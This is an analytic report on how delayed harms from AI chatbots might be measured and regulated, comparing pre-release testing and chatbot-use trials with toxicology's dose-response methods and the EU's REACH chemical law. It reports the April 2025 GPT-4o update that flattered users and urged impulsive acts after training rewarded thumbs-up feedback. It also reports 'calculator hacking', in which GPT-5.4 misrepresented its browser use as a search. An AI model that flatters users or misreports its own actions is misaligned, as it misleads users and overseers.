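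Nobody has done this work yet for delayed harm from AI. Researchers could record how long people spend with a chatbot, or how distressed they are when they lose access to it, but they don't know whether either measure predicts how those people will be doing in three years. An early sign can easily mislead. If Guingrich and Graziano had ended their Replika trial a week earlier, they might have mistaken the chatbot group's stronger wish for company, which soon passed, for a warning.

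### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but soon withdrew the update for sycophancy, or excessive flattery. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

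OpenAI had run four kinds of check. Its automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of real users and kept others on the old version, those who tried the update seemed to like it. The only warning came from employees who chat with each new model before launch, some of whom said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and launched the update. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

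The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained in public. Fortune quotes the writer Tim Urban, who pasted chapters of his manuscript into "Sycophantic GPT" and said he felt like Mark Twain. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

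OpenAI had in effect relied on a poor surrogate. It wanted answers that were good for people, but one thing it measured was whether they clicked a thumbs-up. It had added a reward based on those clicks in training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It then used similar feedback from the A/B test to decide whether to launch, so the test probably had the same flaw as the training. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that people prefer flattering answers when they compare two replies side by side, but grow tired of them when every reply is flattering.

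The behaviour was visible to anyone from the first day, so this case tests whether developers can catch an immediate fault rather than a delayed one. That is the easier problem, and OpenAI's tests still failed. Withdrawing the update soon after release worked, but it depended on users noticing that something was wrong. If an update made people slightly more dependent on ChatGPT over a year, few of them would notice anything to complain about in the first weekend.

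OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch, but flattery has remained a problem. In October 2026, the company updated GPT-6 on its free and cheapest plans, partly to make it less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

### What developers can find before release

Tests before release are best suited to finding dangerous capabilities. If a model can help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, it can do so on the day of its release, so testers do not have to wait for the capability to develop. They can ask the model for help in many different ways and have experts judge the answers. Limited ingenuity or budget may still keep them from finding a request that works, so a clean result does not prove that the capability is absent.

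Rare failures are harder to find because developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). By the rule of three, a model that handles 1,000 typical test requests without a failure could still fail on up to three million in every billion.

Jones and colleagues use a small set of requests to forecast how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer. They send each request many times to estimate its probability of producing one, since a model that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas 99 times may explain it on the hundredth attempt. They then plot the ten highest probabilities on a logarithmic scale. The highest probability to expect rises along a nearly straight line as the number of requests grows, and they extend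 that line to make the forecast. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability in 86% of cases involving misuse. The method assumes that real users send the same kinds of request as the testers. Jones and colleagues checked it for increases of up to a thousandfold, but going from a thousand requests to a billion is a millionfold increase.

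OpenAI's newest method makes the test resemble real use. The company takes old conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes the last reply, and has the new model write another. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the predictions with real use. Across several models, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

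OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers therefore still need to look directly for severe but rare failures.

None of these methods measures what happens to the user. Williams and colleagues examine one reply at a time, and in early experiments they gained little by simulating longer exchanges. Single replies may be enough to estimate how often a model lies about its tools. But a person could become dependent on a chatbot through a thousand individually harmless replies, and a reviewer who checked each one would find nothing wrong.

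### Models that disappear before the harm does

A drug can stay on sale for decades, so doctors can still act on a warning that comes four years after approval. Most AI models do not last that long. The table compares the lifespans of several models with the invented harm's mean delay of three years. Its last column gives the share of cases, among people who started using the model on launch day, that would have appeared by the time it was retired. The share would be smaller for people who started later.

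| Model | Available | Approximate life | Share of cases visible by retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT | November 2025 to March 2026 | 4 months | 11% |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | August 2025 to February 2026 | 6 months | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 12 months | 28% |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | May 2024 to February 2026 | 21 months | 44% |

The launch dates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 come from CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*, and the retirement dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Software developers could still use some of the OpenAI models after OpenAI removed them from ChatGPT. Even the figure for GPT-4o overstates how long most people used the same model, because OpenAI made five major updates to it in its first year and most people had stopped using it long before it was retired. When OpenAI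 (2026) announced its retirement, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

A model's short life matters less where evidence about one version applies to the next, as it does for some behaviour. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was not significantly better. But the rates of 11 had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 8 of those the simulation came closer to the actual rate. They also found that rates often varied more during one model's life than between successive models, so a version number is a poor guide to what a person was exposed to. Changes to the model's standing instructions may account for some of that variation.

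Whether evidence of harm from one version of a model applies to later versions depends on what causes the harm. If people lose touch with friends because a chatbot is available at any hour, every version shares that cause, and a ten-year study that began with GPT-4o would still be informative. If the cause is flattery, which developers increase or reduce between updates, the study might describe a product that no longer exists. It is also hard to tell which version caused a harm, because someone who has used ChatGPT for three years has changed models many times, usually without choosing to. Drug researchers have a similar difficulty with patients who change medicines. Hammad and colleagues warn that a side effect of the old drug may appear after the switch, leading doctors to blame the new one.

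Researchers could partly get round this by recording which version each person used and when, and by testing how each version behaved. That testing requires access to old models, and Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model removes this access for people running long or comparative studies. The company has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again. If it does, researchers could put new questions to an old model, but they could learn how it had affected its users only if someone had tracked those users at the time.

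## How does harm grow with exposure, and what is a "dose" of AI?

Even if five hours a day with a chatbot harms some people, 15 minutes a day may harm no one. Toxicologists face the same uncertainty when they give rats large doses of a chemical and then estimate the risk to people exposed only to traces of it. Their estimate depends on an assumption about how harm changes with dose, and that assumption can determine whether a regulator acts. With AI, researchers also have not agreed on what counts as a dose.

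### The four steps of the Red Book

By the early 1980s, US agencies were struggling to defend their decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and many other substances. Congress provided for a study of how they assessed such risks, and a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, finished it in January 1983. People in the field call its report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the Red Book. The committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

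1. In hazard identification, scientists determine whether exposure to something can cause a particular harm.
2. In dose-response assessment, they estimate how the probability or severity of that harm changes with the amount of exposure.
3. In exposure assessment, they measure or estimate how much of it people meet, how often and for how long.
4. In risk characterization, they combine the dose-response and exposure estimates to work out how much harm to expect, and how uncertain that figure is.

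Suppose researchers suspect that a chatbot makes people lonely. To estimate how much loneliness it causes in a whole country, they would have to show that it can cause loneliness, estimate the effect at each level of use, and find out how many people use it at each level. Most research on AI companions is still at the first step, hazard identification.

Deciding what to do about a risk is a separate task, which the committee called risk management. It includes the value judgements about which risks are acceptable and which costs are reasonable, according to the chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment*. Scientists might estimate that a solvent will cause ten cancers a year, but officials still have to decide whether ten is too many.

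The committee did not believe anyone could keep the two tasks completely apart. It listed 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment at which an assessor may have to make a judgement, such as whether to count benign tumours as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. The science often supports more than one answer, and an official who wants to regulate a substance could favour the more cautious ones. Some reformers wanted to prevent this by moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies. The committee recommended no radical reorganisation because it saw incomplete data as the basic problem, which a new office would also face.

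### The shape of the curve

Under the linear no-threshold model, every dose carries some extra risk, and halving the dose halves that risk. Under a threshold model, doses below a certain level do no harm, perhaps because the body can repair a little damage. A non-monotonic curve changes direction, so a moderate dose may have more effect than a large one.

In a hypothetical study, five hours of chatbot use a day causes depression in an extra 10% of users. Another 100 million people use the same chatbot for 15 minutes a day. Fifteen minutes is a twentieth of five hours, so under the linear model their extra risk is a twentieth of 10%, or 0.5%. If harm begins only above one hour a day, their extra risk is zero. The table also includes a model in which risk rises with the square of the time spent.

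| Assumed curve | Extra risk at 15 minutes a day | Cases among 100 million light users |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no threshold | 0.5% | 500,000 |
| Rising with the square of use | 0.025% | 25,000 |
| Threshold at one hour | 0% | 0 |

All three curves fit the study's result because the study measured the risk only at five hours. A government could cite that result to justify either an urgent campaign or doing nothing.

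Estimates from real data can differ almost as widely. The Red Book committee described a 1981 report in which scientists used three models to estimate the dose of a cancer-causing nitrosamine that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two of the models gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion. The third gave 2.7, roughly 70 to 90 times as high. Such models often fit the results of animal experiments about equally well, so scientists can't tell from the fit which is right.

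Larger experiments are of limited help. The biggest animal study the committee knew of used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour rates by 1%. Agencies often worry about smaller risks, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Bladder tumours in that study at first seemed to increase only above a threshold dose, but when analysts plotted the same data on a finer scale, the number of tumours rose with dose even at the lowest doses.

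AI researchers have one advantage here, because they can test people at the doses ordinary users get. If 5% of people would become depressed anyway, detecting an increase of half a percentage point takes about 63,000 people in two equal groups, by the calculation in the previous section. A large AI company could recruit that many light users, so it would not have to extrapolate from heavy ones. The trial would still miss any harm that appeared after it ended.

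For harms they believe have a threshold, toxicologists traditionally start from the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose in a study at which researchers find no significant harmful effect. If rats receive 5, 50 or 500 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day, and only those on 500 develop liver damage, the level is 50. Regulators then usually divide by ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. They may divide by another ten if the study was short.

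Harm may still occur at a no-observed-adverse-effect level. If ten rats on a given dose all stay healthy, the true rate of harm at that dose could still be as high as 26%. A small study is more likely to miss harm, so it tends to produce a higher "safe" level than a large one. Safety factors make up for some of this, but they come from experience with chemicals. If a four-week chatbot trial found no harm at an hour a day, dividing by ten for vulnerable people and by ten again for the shortness of the trial would give a limit of 36 seconds a day. Both concerns are reasonable, but no evidence about chatbots supports using a factor of ten for either.

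### How defaults decide outcomes

A default is the assumption an agency uses when the data are inconclusive. The strictest default in US law came from the Delaney Clause, the 1958 ban on cancer-causing food additives. By banning these additives at any dose, Congress had already made the risk-management decision for all of them, so the assessment in effect stopped at hazard identification. A manufacturer gained nothing by showing that people ate very little of an additive.

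Radiation protection in the United States has relied on the linear no-threshold model since the 1950s. In 2015 petitioners asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop using it as the main basis for its standards, and in 2021 the commissioners refused, according to Beyond Nuclear (2025), a group that campaigns against nuclear power. President Trump reopened the question in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He told the commission to reconsider both the linear model and the rule that exposures should be "as low as reasonably achievable", and to consider fixed limits. Bogen notes in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* that the order cited no supporting evidence. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2025), which opposes the change, warned that it could let the public receive 100 to 1,000 times as much radiation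 as the rules then allowed. This is a critic's estimate, but it indicates how much the permitted exposure can depend on which dose-response curve regulators choose.

The EPA has also changed who assesses how toxic chemicals are. Since 1985 its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) had published toxicity estimates for individual chemicals, for use across the agency. These cover hazard identification and dose-response but not exposure. In a 2026 memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, EPA deputy administrator Fotouhi transferred this work to the offices that write the rules on air, water, chemicals and waste. He also told those offices to review past decisions that had relied on IRIS, although the existing assessments remain public. Two months earlier the head of the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, had called for an end to the programme (Bloomberg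 Government, *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values*, 2026). Environmental scientists told ProPublica that the review could extend to long-settled standards, such as those for arsenic in drinking water.

Fotouhi describes the shape of the curve and the size of the safety factors as "science policy judgments". The Red Book committee took the same view. He argues that different laws call for different judgements, and that cautious assumptions produce implausible results when assessors combine them. The second argument has some force, since three safety factors of ten multiply to a thousand. His example is ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals and manufacturers use to sterilise medical equipment. Critics said the IRIS value for it was at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the body. By the EPA's recent estimate, the choice of curve and the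 use of a cautious statistical limit together made the value up to five times too low.

But an office that both writes a rule and chooses the dose-response curve behind it faces the temptation, described by the Red Book committee, to choose a more cautious curve when it wants to regulate and a less cautious one when it does not. The centralised programme offered some protection against this, but centralising also meant that the estimates suited some laws badly.

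Both the president and Fotouhi object to limits below natural levels. Such limits may well be impractical, but the fact that an exposure occurs naturally does not show that there is a threshold below which it is harmless. If the linear model is right, natural radiation causes some cancers, and radiation from a nuclear plant causes a few more. Whether it is worth paying to prevent them is a question for risk management.

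The choice of default curve also determines who has the burden of proof. If regulators assume a linear curve, a company that wants a looser limit has to show that a threshold exists. If they assume a threshold, anyone who wants a tighter limit has to show harm below it. Neither side can usually prove its case at very low doses, so in practice the default decides which side prevails. Treating light use of AI as harmless until someone shows otherwise is also a default, even if it is unwritten.

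### Minutes a day

The Red Book lists "What is the proper unit of dose?" among the questions assessors must answer. The answer is not obvious even for chemicals. Researchers know how much of a chemical they gave an animal, but usually not how much reached the organ it damaged. Minutes spent with a chatbot, like the amount of a chemical given, are easy to record, but two people who each chat for 20 minutes may differ greatly in how much they confide or how much advice they follow.

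The four-week chatbot trial with 981 people, mentioned earlier, shows why minutes of use are hard to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

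This may not be a dose-response relationship, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but let participants choose how much to use it. Suppose a fifth of them went through a break-up or lost a job that month, and so felt lonelier and chatted for ten minutes a day instead of five. Loneliness would then rise with use even if the chatbot had no effect. Limiting everyone to five minutes would help nobody and might take away some comfort. The researchers adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, which removes part of the problem but doesn't account for what happened to them during the month.

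The doses were also small. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides almost no information about someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day. To find out how harm changes with time spent, researchers would have to randomly assign people different amounts of time, and enough participants would have to keep to them.

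### Years of use

An experiment from May to July 2026 did randomise the amount of use, though only by having people stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They asked half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

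Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). A shift of that size would move a person of average loneliness past about 4% of the population. The two-week group also met more people face to face and felt better supported. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI. If this explains the result, AI use can make people lonelier even if they don't treat a chatbot as a friend.

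Zhao and colleagues then compared two possible measures of dose. Minutes of daily AI use made no difference to how much people's loneliness fell when they stopped (p = 0.965), but loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.021). This would fit a harm that builds up slowly as people lose the habit of asking one another for help. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, the link to lower well-being also depended on continued use.

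But people chose when to open their accounts, and those who did so in 2023 may differ from those who did so in 2026 in their jobs, age or friendships, any of which could affect how they respond to two weeks without AI. Random assignment shows that stopping had an effect, but not that years of use made the effect larger. The lack of a link with daily minutes is also weak evidence that minutes do not matter, because participants estimated their own use, which people often do badly. The study also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so it could not compare light use with almost none.

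Stopping had no significant effect on people's emotional state, on their broader psychological well-being or on how long they worked. The experiment had other limits as well:

- Everyone in it had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt unable to stop are probably missing.
- Participants knew which group they were in. Those who stopped for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others, and either fact could have coloured their answers.
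- About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey. Reweighting the data to allow for this gave similar results.
- Of those in the two-week group who did complete it, 19% had broken the rules at least once, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. People in that group said they were using AI less than the other group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. If loneliness depended only on how much AI someone used that week, it should have returned as they resumed using AI. Perhaps they had rebuilt some habits of asking other people. In that case the harm is at least partly reversible, and a person's current use would be a poor measure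 of it.

A dose measured in years of use leaves out the user's age. The Red Book committee asked whether a total dose carries the same risk in early childhood as in old age. A year of relying on a chatbot at 12, when a child is still learning to write and make friends, may matter more than a year at 40, and studies of adults cannot show whether it does.

### What the AI does, and how strongly

A dose could also describe the product itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how friendly an AI model was. They identified a pattern in the model's internal calculations that corresponds to warm, self-disclosing, relationship-building replies. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they made five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to intensely friendly (+1), with the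 unaltered model at 0. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The friendlier versions increased people's attachment to the model. People who used them were about six points sadder at the end of conversations, on a 100-point scale, than people who used the colder versions. But attachment peaked at a moderate setting of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, perhaps because people found the most intense version off-putting. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28.

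Many animal tests start with the highest dose the animals can tolerate, on the assumption that a larger dose has a larger effect. A company that similarly tested only its friendliest chatbot would underestimate how attached people become to a milder one. A regulator that ordered a company to make an extremely friendly chatbot less friendly might make it more appealing.

The effect of a model's friendliness also depended on repeated use. In a second trial, Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 people talk to a model only once. A month later, the model's friendliness had made no significant difference to whether they wanted AI companionship in future. Among people who had talked to a model every weekday, those with the friendlier versions wanted it about six points more. Recording only the model's setting, or only the number of conversations, would miss part of this pattern.

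Attachment is not harm in itself, and four weeks with the friendlier versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters, however, ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the emotional group was no worse off. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that emotional conversations brought no benefit and did no direct damage. Either way, the effect of ten minutes may depend on the subject, so anyone counting minutes would also need to record what people were doing.

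### How many people it reaches

Regulators could instead add up exposure across a population. In the invented example, 100 million people using the chatbot for 15 minutes a day spend 25 million hours a day on it in total, as do five million people using it for five hours a day. Under the linear model, each group has 500,000 cases, so a regulator needs to know only the total hours. With a threshold at one hour, the light users have no cases and the heavy users still have 500,000, so a regulator can't estimate harm from the total without knowing how the hours are distributed across users.

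Legislators often rely on measures that are easier to obtain than exposure. REACH sets its data requirements partly by how many tonnes of a chemical a company makes or imports, and some AI rules go by the amount of computation used to train a model. Tonnage is a rough guide to how much of a substance people might be exposed to. Training computation is closer to a measure of hazard, because it roughly indicates what a model can do and stays the same even if nobody uses the model.

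Counting users also leaves out people who are affected by AI without using it, such as job applicants whom a hiring program ranks too low. For them, a better measure might be the share of employers that use the program. The harm from each additional employer that adopts it depends on how many already use it, which a curve based on one person's exposure does not capture.

### Where the idea of a dose fails

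The idea of a dose fails most clearly with one-off misuse. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, the victims may never have used it, so their dose is zero, and the attacker may have needed only one good answer. Limiting everyone to an hour a day could protect people whose risk grows with use, but the attacker could get the answer in the first minute. Average use across the population would be no guide to the size of the damage.

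Developers can still estimate how likely such an event is. If 1,000 people independently try to misuse a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The result depends on how many people try and how well the safeguards work, and engineers use similar calculations for accidents in industrial plants. A hidden defect triggered by one rare request works in much the same way. Years of ordinary use need not make the defect worse, but they give more people the chance to trigger it by accident.

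## What must a company show before selling a chemical under REACH?

For most chemicals sold in the European Union, the manufacturer has had to supply data but has not had to convince anyone that the chemical is safe. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, has four stages (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction), and the burden of proof changes from one to the next.

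| Stage | Who has to show something | What they have to show | If they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company | That its file contains the required data | It may not sell |
| Evaluation | The authorities | That they need more data | Sales continue |
| Authorisation | The company | That it controls the risk, or that the benefits are greater and no suitable alternative exists | The use must stop |
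| Restriction | The authorities | That the risk is unacceptable | Sales continue |

### Registration is not approval

Article 5, *No data, no market* (2006), forbids companies from making or selling a substance in the EU without registering it, where the regulation requires registration. The duty applies to each company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year. The company sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier that identifies the substance, lists its uses, classifies its hazards, gives advice on safe use and summarises the test results.

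ECHA then has three weeks to check that nothing is missing. The regulation expressly excludes the quality and adequacy of the data from this check. If the company hears no objection in that time, it may start production. A company can therefore register a substance that its own tests show to be carcinogenic, provided the dossier reports this and explains how to control the risk.

REACH makes manufacturers responsible for ensuring that their products do no harm, and the European Parliament and Council based it on the precautionary principle. But a company can be responsible for safety without having to prove it to a regulator before the first sale. Pre-market approval, which applies to medicines, requires that proof as well.

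### What each tonnage band adds

The amount of data a company must provide depends on how much of the substance it makes or imports in a year. A company that makes or imports more must also meet the requirements for smaller amounts. The table gives only examples of these requirements.

| Tonnes a year | Examples of what the band adds |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, a single dose by mouth, short tests on water fleas and algae |
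| 10 or more | 28 days of repeated doses, a screening test for effects on reproduction, a short test on fish, a chemical safety report |
| 100 or more | 90 days of repeated doses, effects on the fetus, longer tests on aquatic animals, build-up in fish |
| 1,000 or more | Effects on the fetus in a second species, a fuller study of reproduction, in some cases a cancer study |

A company may omit some tests if it can justify doing so, for example with data on a closely related substance or evidence that hardly anyone will be exposed.

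A company can start selling a chemical before it finishes the tests most likely to reveal a delayed harm, which are in the top two bands. If it lacks the results, it submits a testing proposal. ECHA publishes any proposal that involves vertebrate animals and gives outsiders 45 days to send in existing studies that might make the test unnecessary. For a new substance, the agency has 180 days to draft a decision, and the company has to run the test only after the final decision. This process spares animals, but it lets a company sell hundreds of tonnes of a new chemical before anyone has given it to rats for 90 days, the length of the 3M study in which every monkey on the highest dose died.

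Even a 90-day test is short compared with the decades over which people may be exposed. Toxicologists partly make up for this by using high doses and animals with short lives. A laboratory rat lives two or three years, so 90 days is about a tenth of its life. AI researchers have no such shortcut for studying what ten years of chatbot use does to a person, because they can't test chatbots on animals.

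At 10 tonnes a year or more, the company must also write a chemical safety report. The report assesses the hazards to health and the environment, the danger of fire or explosion, and whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. If the substance is hazardous or persistent, the company must also estimate exposure for each identified use and characterise the risk. These are essentially the four steps of the Red Book, but the company carries them out instead of a government agency. Because the company wants to sell the substance, it may be tempted to choose less cautious assumptions, so the system depends on someone checking its work.

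### Checking after sales have begun

In a step called evaluation, ECHA examines a share of the dossiers to see whether the data meet the requirements. It originally had to examine at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, raised that minimum to 20% in 2020. National authorities also evaluate individual substances that may pose a risk, and they can demand information beyond the standard list.

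A company can normally avoid such a demand if it stops making the substance when it receives the draft decision. Its registration then lapses, and the authorities normally can't ask it for anything more. They still can if there is a potential long-term risk to which the company's product has contributed significantly. Without that exception, a company could sell a chemical for years and stop as soon as someone asked about its long-term effects.

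### When the company has to justify a use

Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, damage fertility or persist in the environment and build up in living things. A national government, or ECHA at the Commission's request, must first make the case that a substance belongs in this group. The substance then goes on a candidate list, from which the Commission can move it to the list of substances that need authorisation. After a "sunset date", nobody may use a substance on this second list without permission, unless the use is exempt.

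At that point the burden of proof moves to the company. It can show that it adequately controls the risk, which generally means keeping exposure below a safe threshold. If scientists can't establish a threshold, or if the substance is persistent enough to fall under a special rule, the company must instead show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

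The Commission grants permission for specific uses and sets a review date. A company that applies at least 18 months before the sunset date may keep selling or using the chemical until the Commission decides, so it benefits from any delay even though it has the burden of proof.

### When the authorities have to show a risk

A restriction can ban a substance or limit its use, whether or not the substance is on the authorisation list. For a restriction, a national government or ECHA has to prepare a dossier showing that companies do not adequately control a risk and that the risk calls for action across the EU. The Commission must also consider the economic effects and the alternatives. But the Commission can restrict consumer use of a substance without the usual dossier and committee opinions if the substance is a known or presumed cause of cancer, inherited mutations or reproductive damage.

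The ordinary procedure is slow even if every deadline is met. The authorities have 12 months to prepare the dossier, and ECHA's committees have 30 days to check its form and another 12 months to give their opinions. The Commission then has three months to draft the restriction and must give governments at least 45 days to read it before they vote. These periods add up to almost two and a half years, and companies usually get extra time to adapt after the vote.

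In practice it can take much longer. Five European countries proposed a broad restriction on PFAS in January 2023. More than three years later, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall said that the Commission's own proposal could still come by the end of 2026, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted between 2022 and July 2026, or between two and three a year. One restriction can cover many substances, but this is still slow when companies have registered more than 10,000 substances.

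### Deadlines for chemicals already on sale

When REACH took effect in 2007, companies were already selling thousands of chemicals about which regulators knew little. The US Toxic Substances Control Act had let such chemicals stay on the market without testing. The EU let them stay too, but set deadlines for the data:

- By 1 December 2010, companies had to register substances they made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. The same deadline applied from 100 tonnes for those most toxic to aquatic life, and from one tonne for those known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm.
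- By 1 June 2013, they had to register the rest from 100 tonnes.
- By 1 June 2018, they had to register the rest from one tonne.

To use these deadlines, companies had to give ECHA basic details in advance, mostly in the second half of 2008. The order of the deadlines made sense, because the chemicals with the largest volumes and worst known hazards came first. By the end, companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists 32,515 completed registrations for the last deadline, covering 10,708 substances, or about three companies for each substance.

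REACH kept lighter requirements for some existing substances. For one at 1 to 10 tonnes a year that showed no particular warning signs, companies had to supply only its physical and chemical properties, such as flammability, and any safety data they already had. The regulation also exempted polymers, including Teflon, from registration until officials could find a practical way to choose which ones needed it. The September 2025 version still contains this exemption.

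After leaving the EU, Britain set up its own version of REACH, let companies carry over their EU registrations, and postponed the deadlines for submitting the data. Five years later, most dossiers still contained little data, according to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025* by the HSE, the British regulator. The HSE therefore concentrated its checks on new substances. It completed 13 checks in 2025, and six led to draft decisions.

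### How well it has worked

REACH has produced a large public store of data on chemicals whose makers previously had little duty to test them. But in its report on 2021 to 2025, ECHA identified gaps in the data, poor quality and late updates as problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). The Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026), which summarises the same report, notes that dossiers have improved but many substances still await full evaluation. Companies also made about 18,900 initial registrations in those five years, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026).

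Inspectors find that some companies do not register at all. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a briefing for environment ministers, describes 2,603 checks in 29 countries. A third of the substances in imported mixtures lacked the registration that REACH required. Inspectors also found that 16% of the restricted substances they checked did not comply with the rules. The checks were targeted, so these rates may be higher than in the market as a whole, but they still suggest that "no data, no market" is hard to enforce at the border, especially when consumers order small parcels online.

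The cost is harder to establish. When the Commission proposed the law in 2003, it estimated direct costs to the chemical industry of about €2.3 billion over 11 years. That estimate was a forecast based on a draft of the law, and it excludes what companies spend replacing restricted substances.

The Commission announced a revision in 2020 to fix several of these problems, but it never reached the European Parliament. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version in September 2025. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), Roswall dropped the plan on 27 April 2026, saying companies needed legal certainty. Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had counted 93 meetings between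 members of the Commission and industry, and 14 with civil society.

The Commission now plans to update REACH through committees of national officials, for example by adding data requirements for newly recognised hazards. Weizman describes this as a way of excluding the Parliament (*Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*, 2026). In November 2026 ministers approved simpler rules on labelling chemicals, but these do not revise REACH (*EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, The Brussels Times, 2026). If a revision of chemical law can be abandoned after more than five years, legislators who write a list of required tests for AI models should make the list easy to update.

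### Tonnes and computing power

The EU's AI Act also uses a quantity as a proxy for risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer then has extra duties.

Tonnage does not reflect a chemical's potency or how much of it accumulates. A gram of one chemical can do more damage than a tonne of another. A company that makes nine tonnes a year of a substance that never breaks down will have added 90 tonnes to the world after ten years without reaching the 10-tonne band. Ten such companies would add 90 tonnes every year, and none would have to write a chemical safety report. REACH partly corrects for this, because the authorities consider companies' combined tonnage when they choose substances to evaluate.

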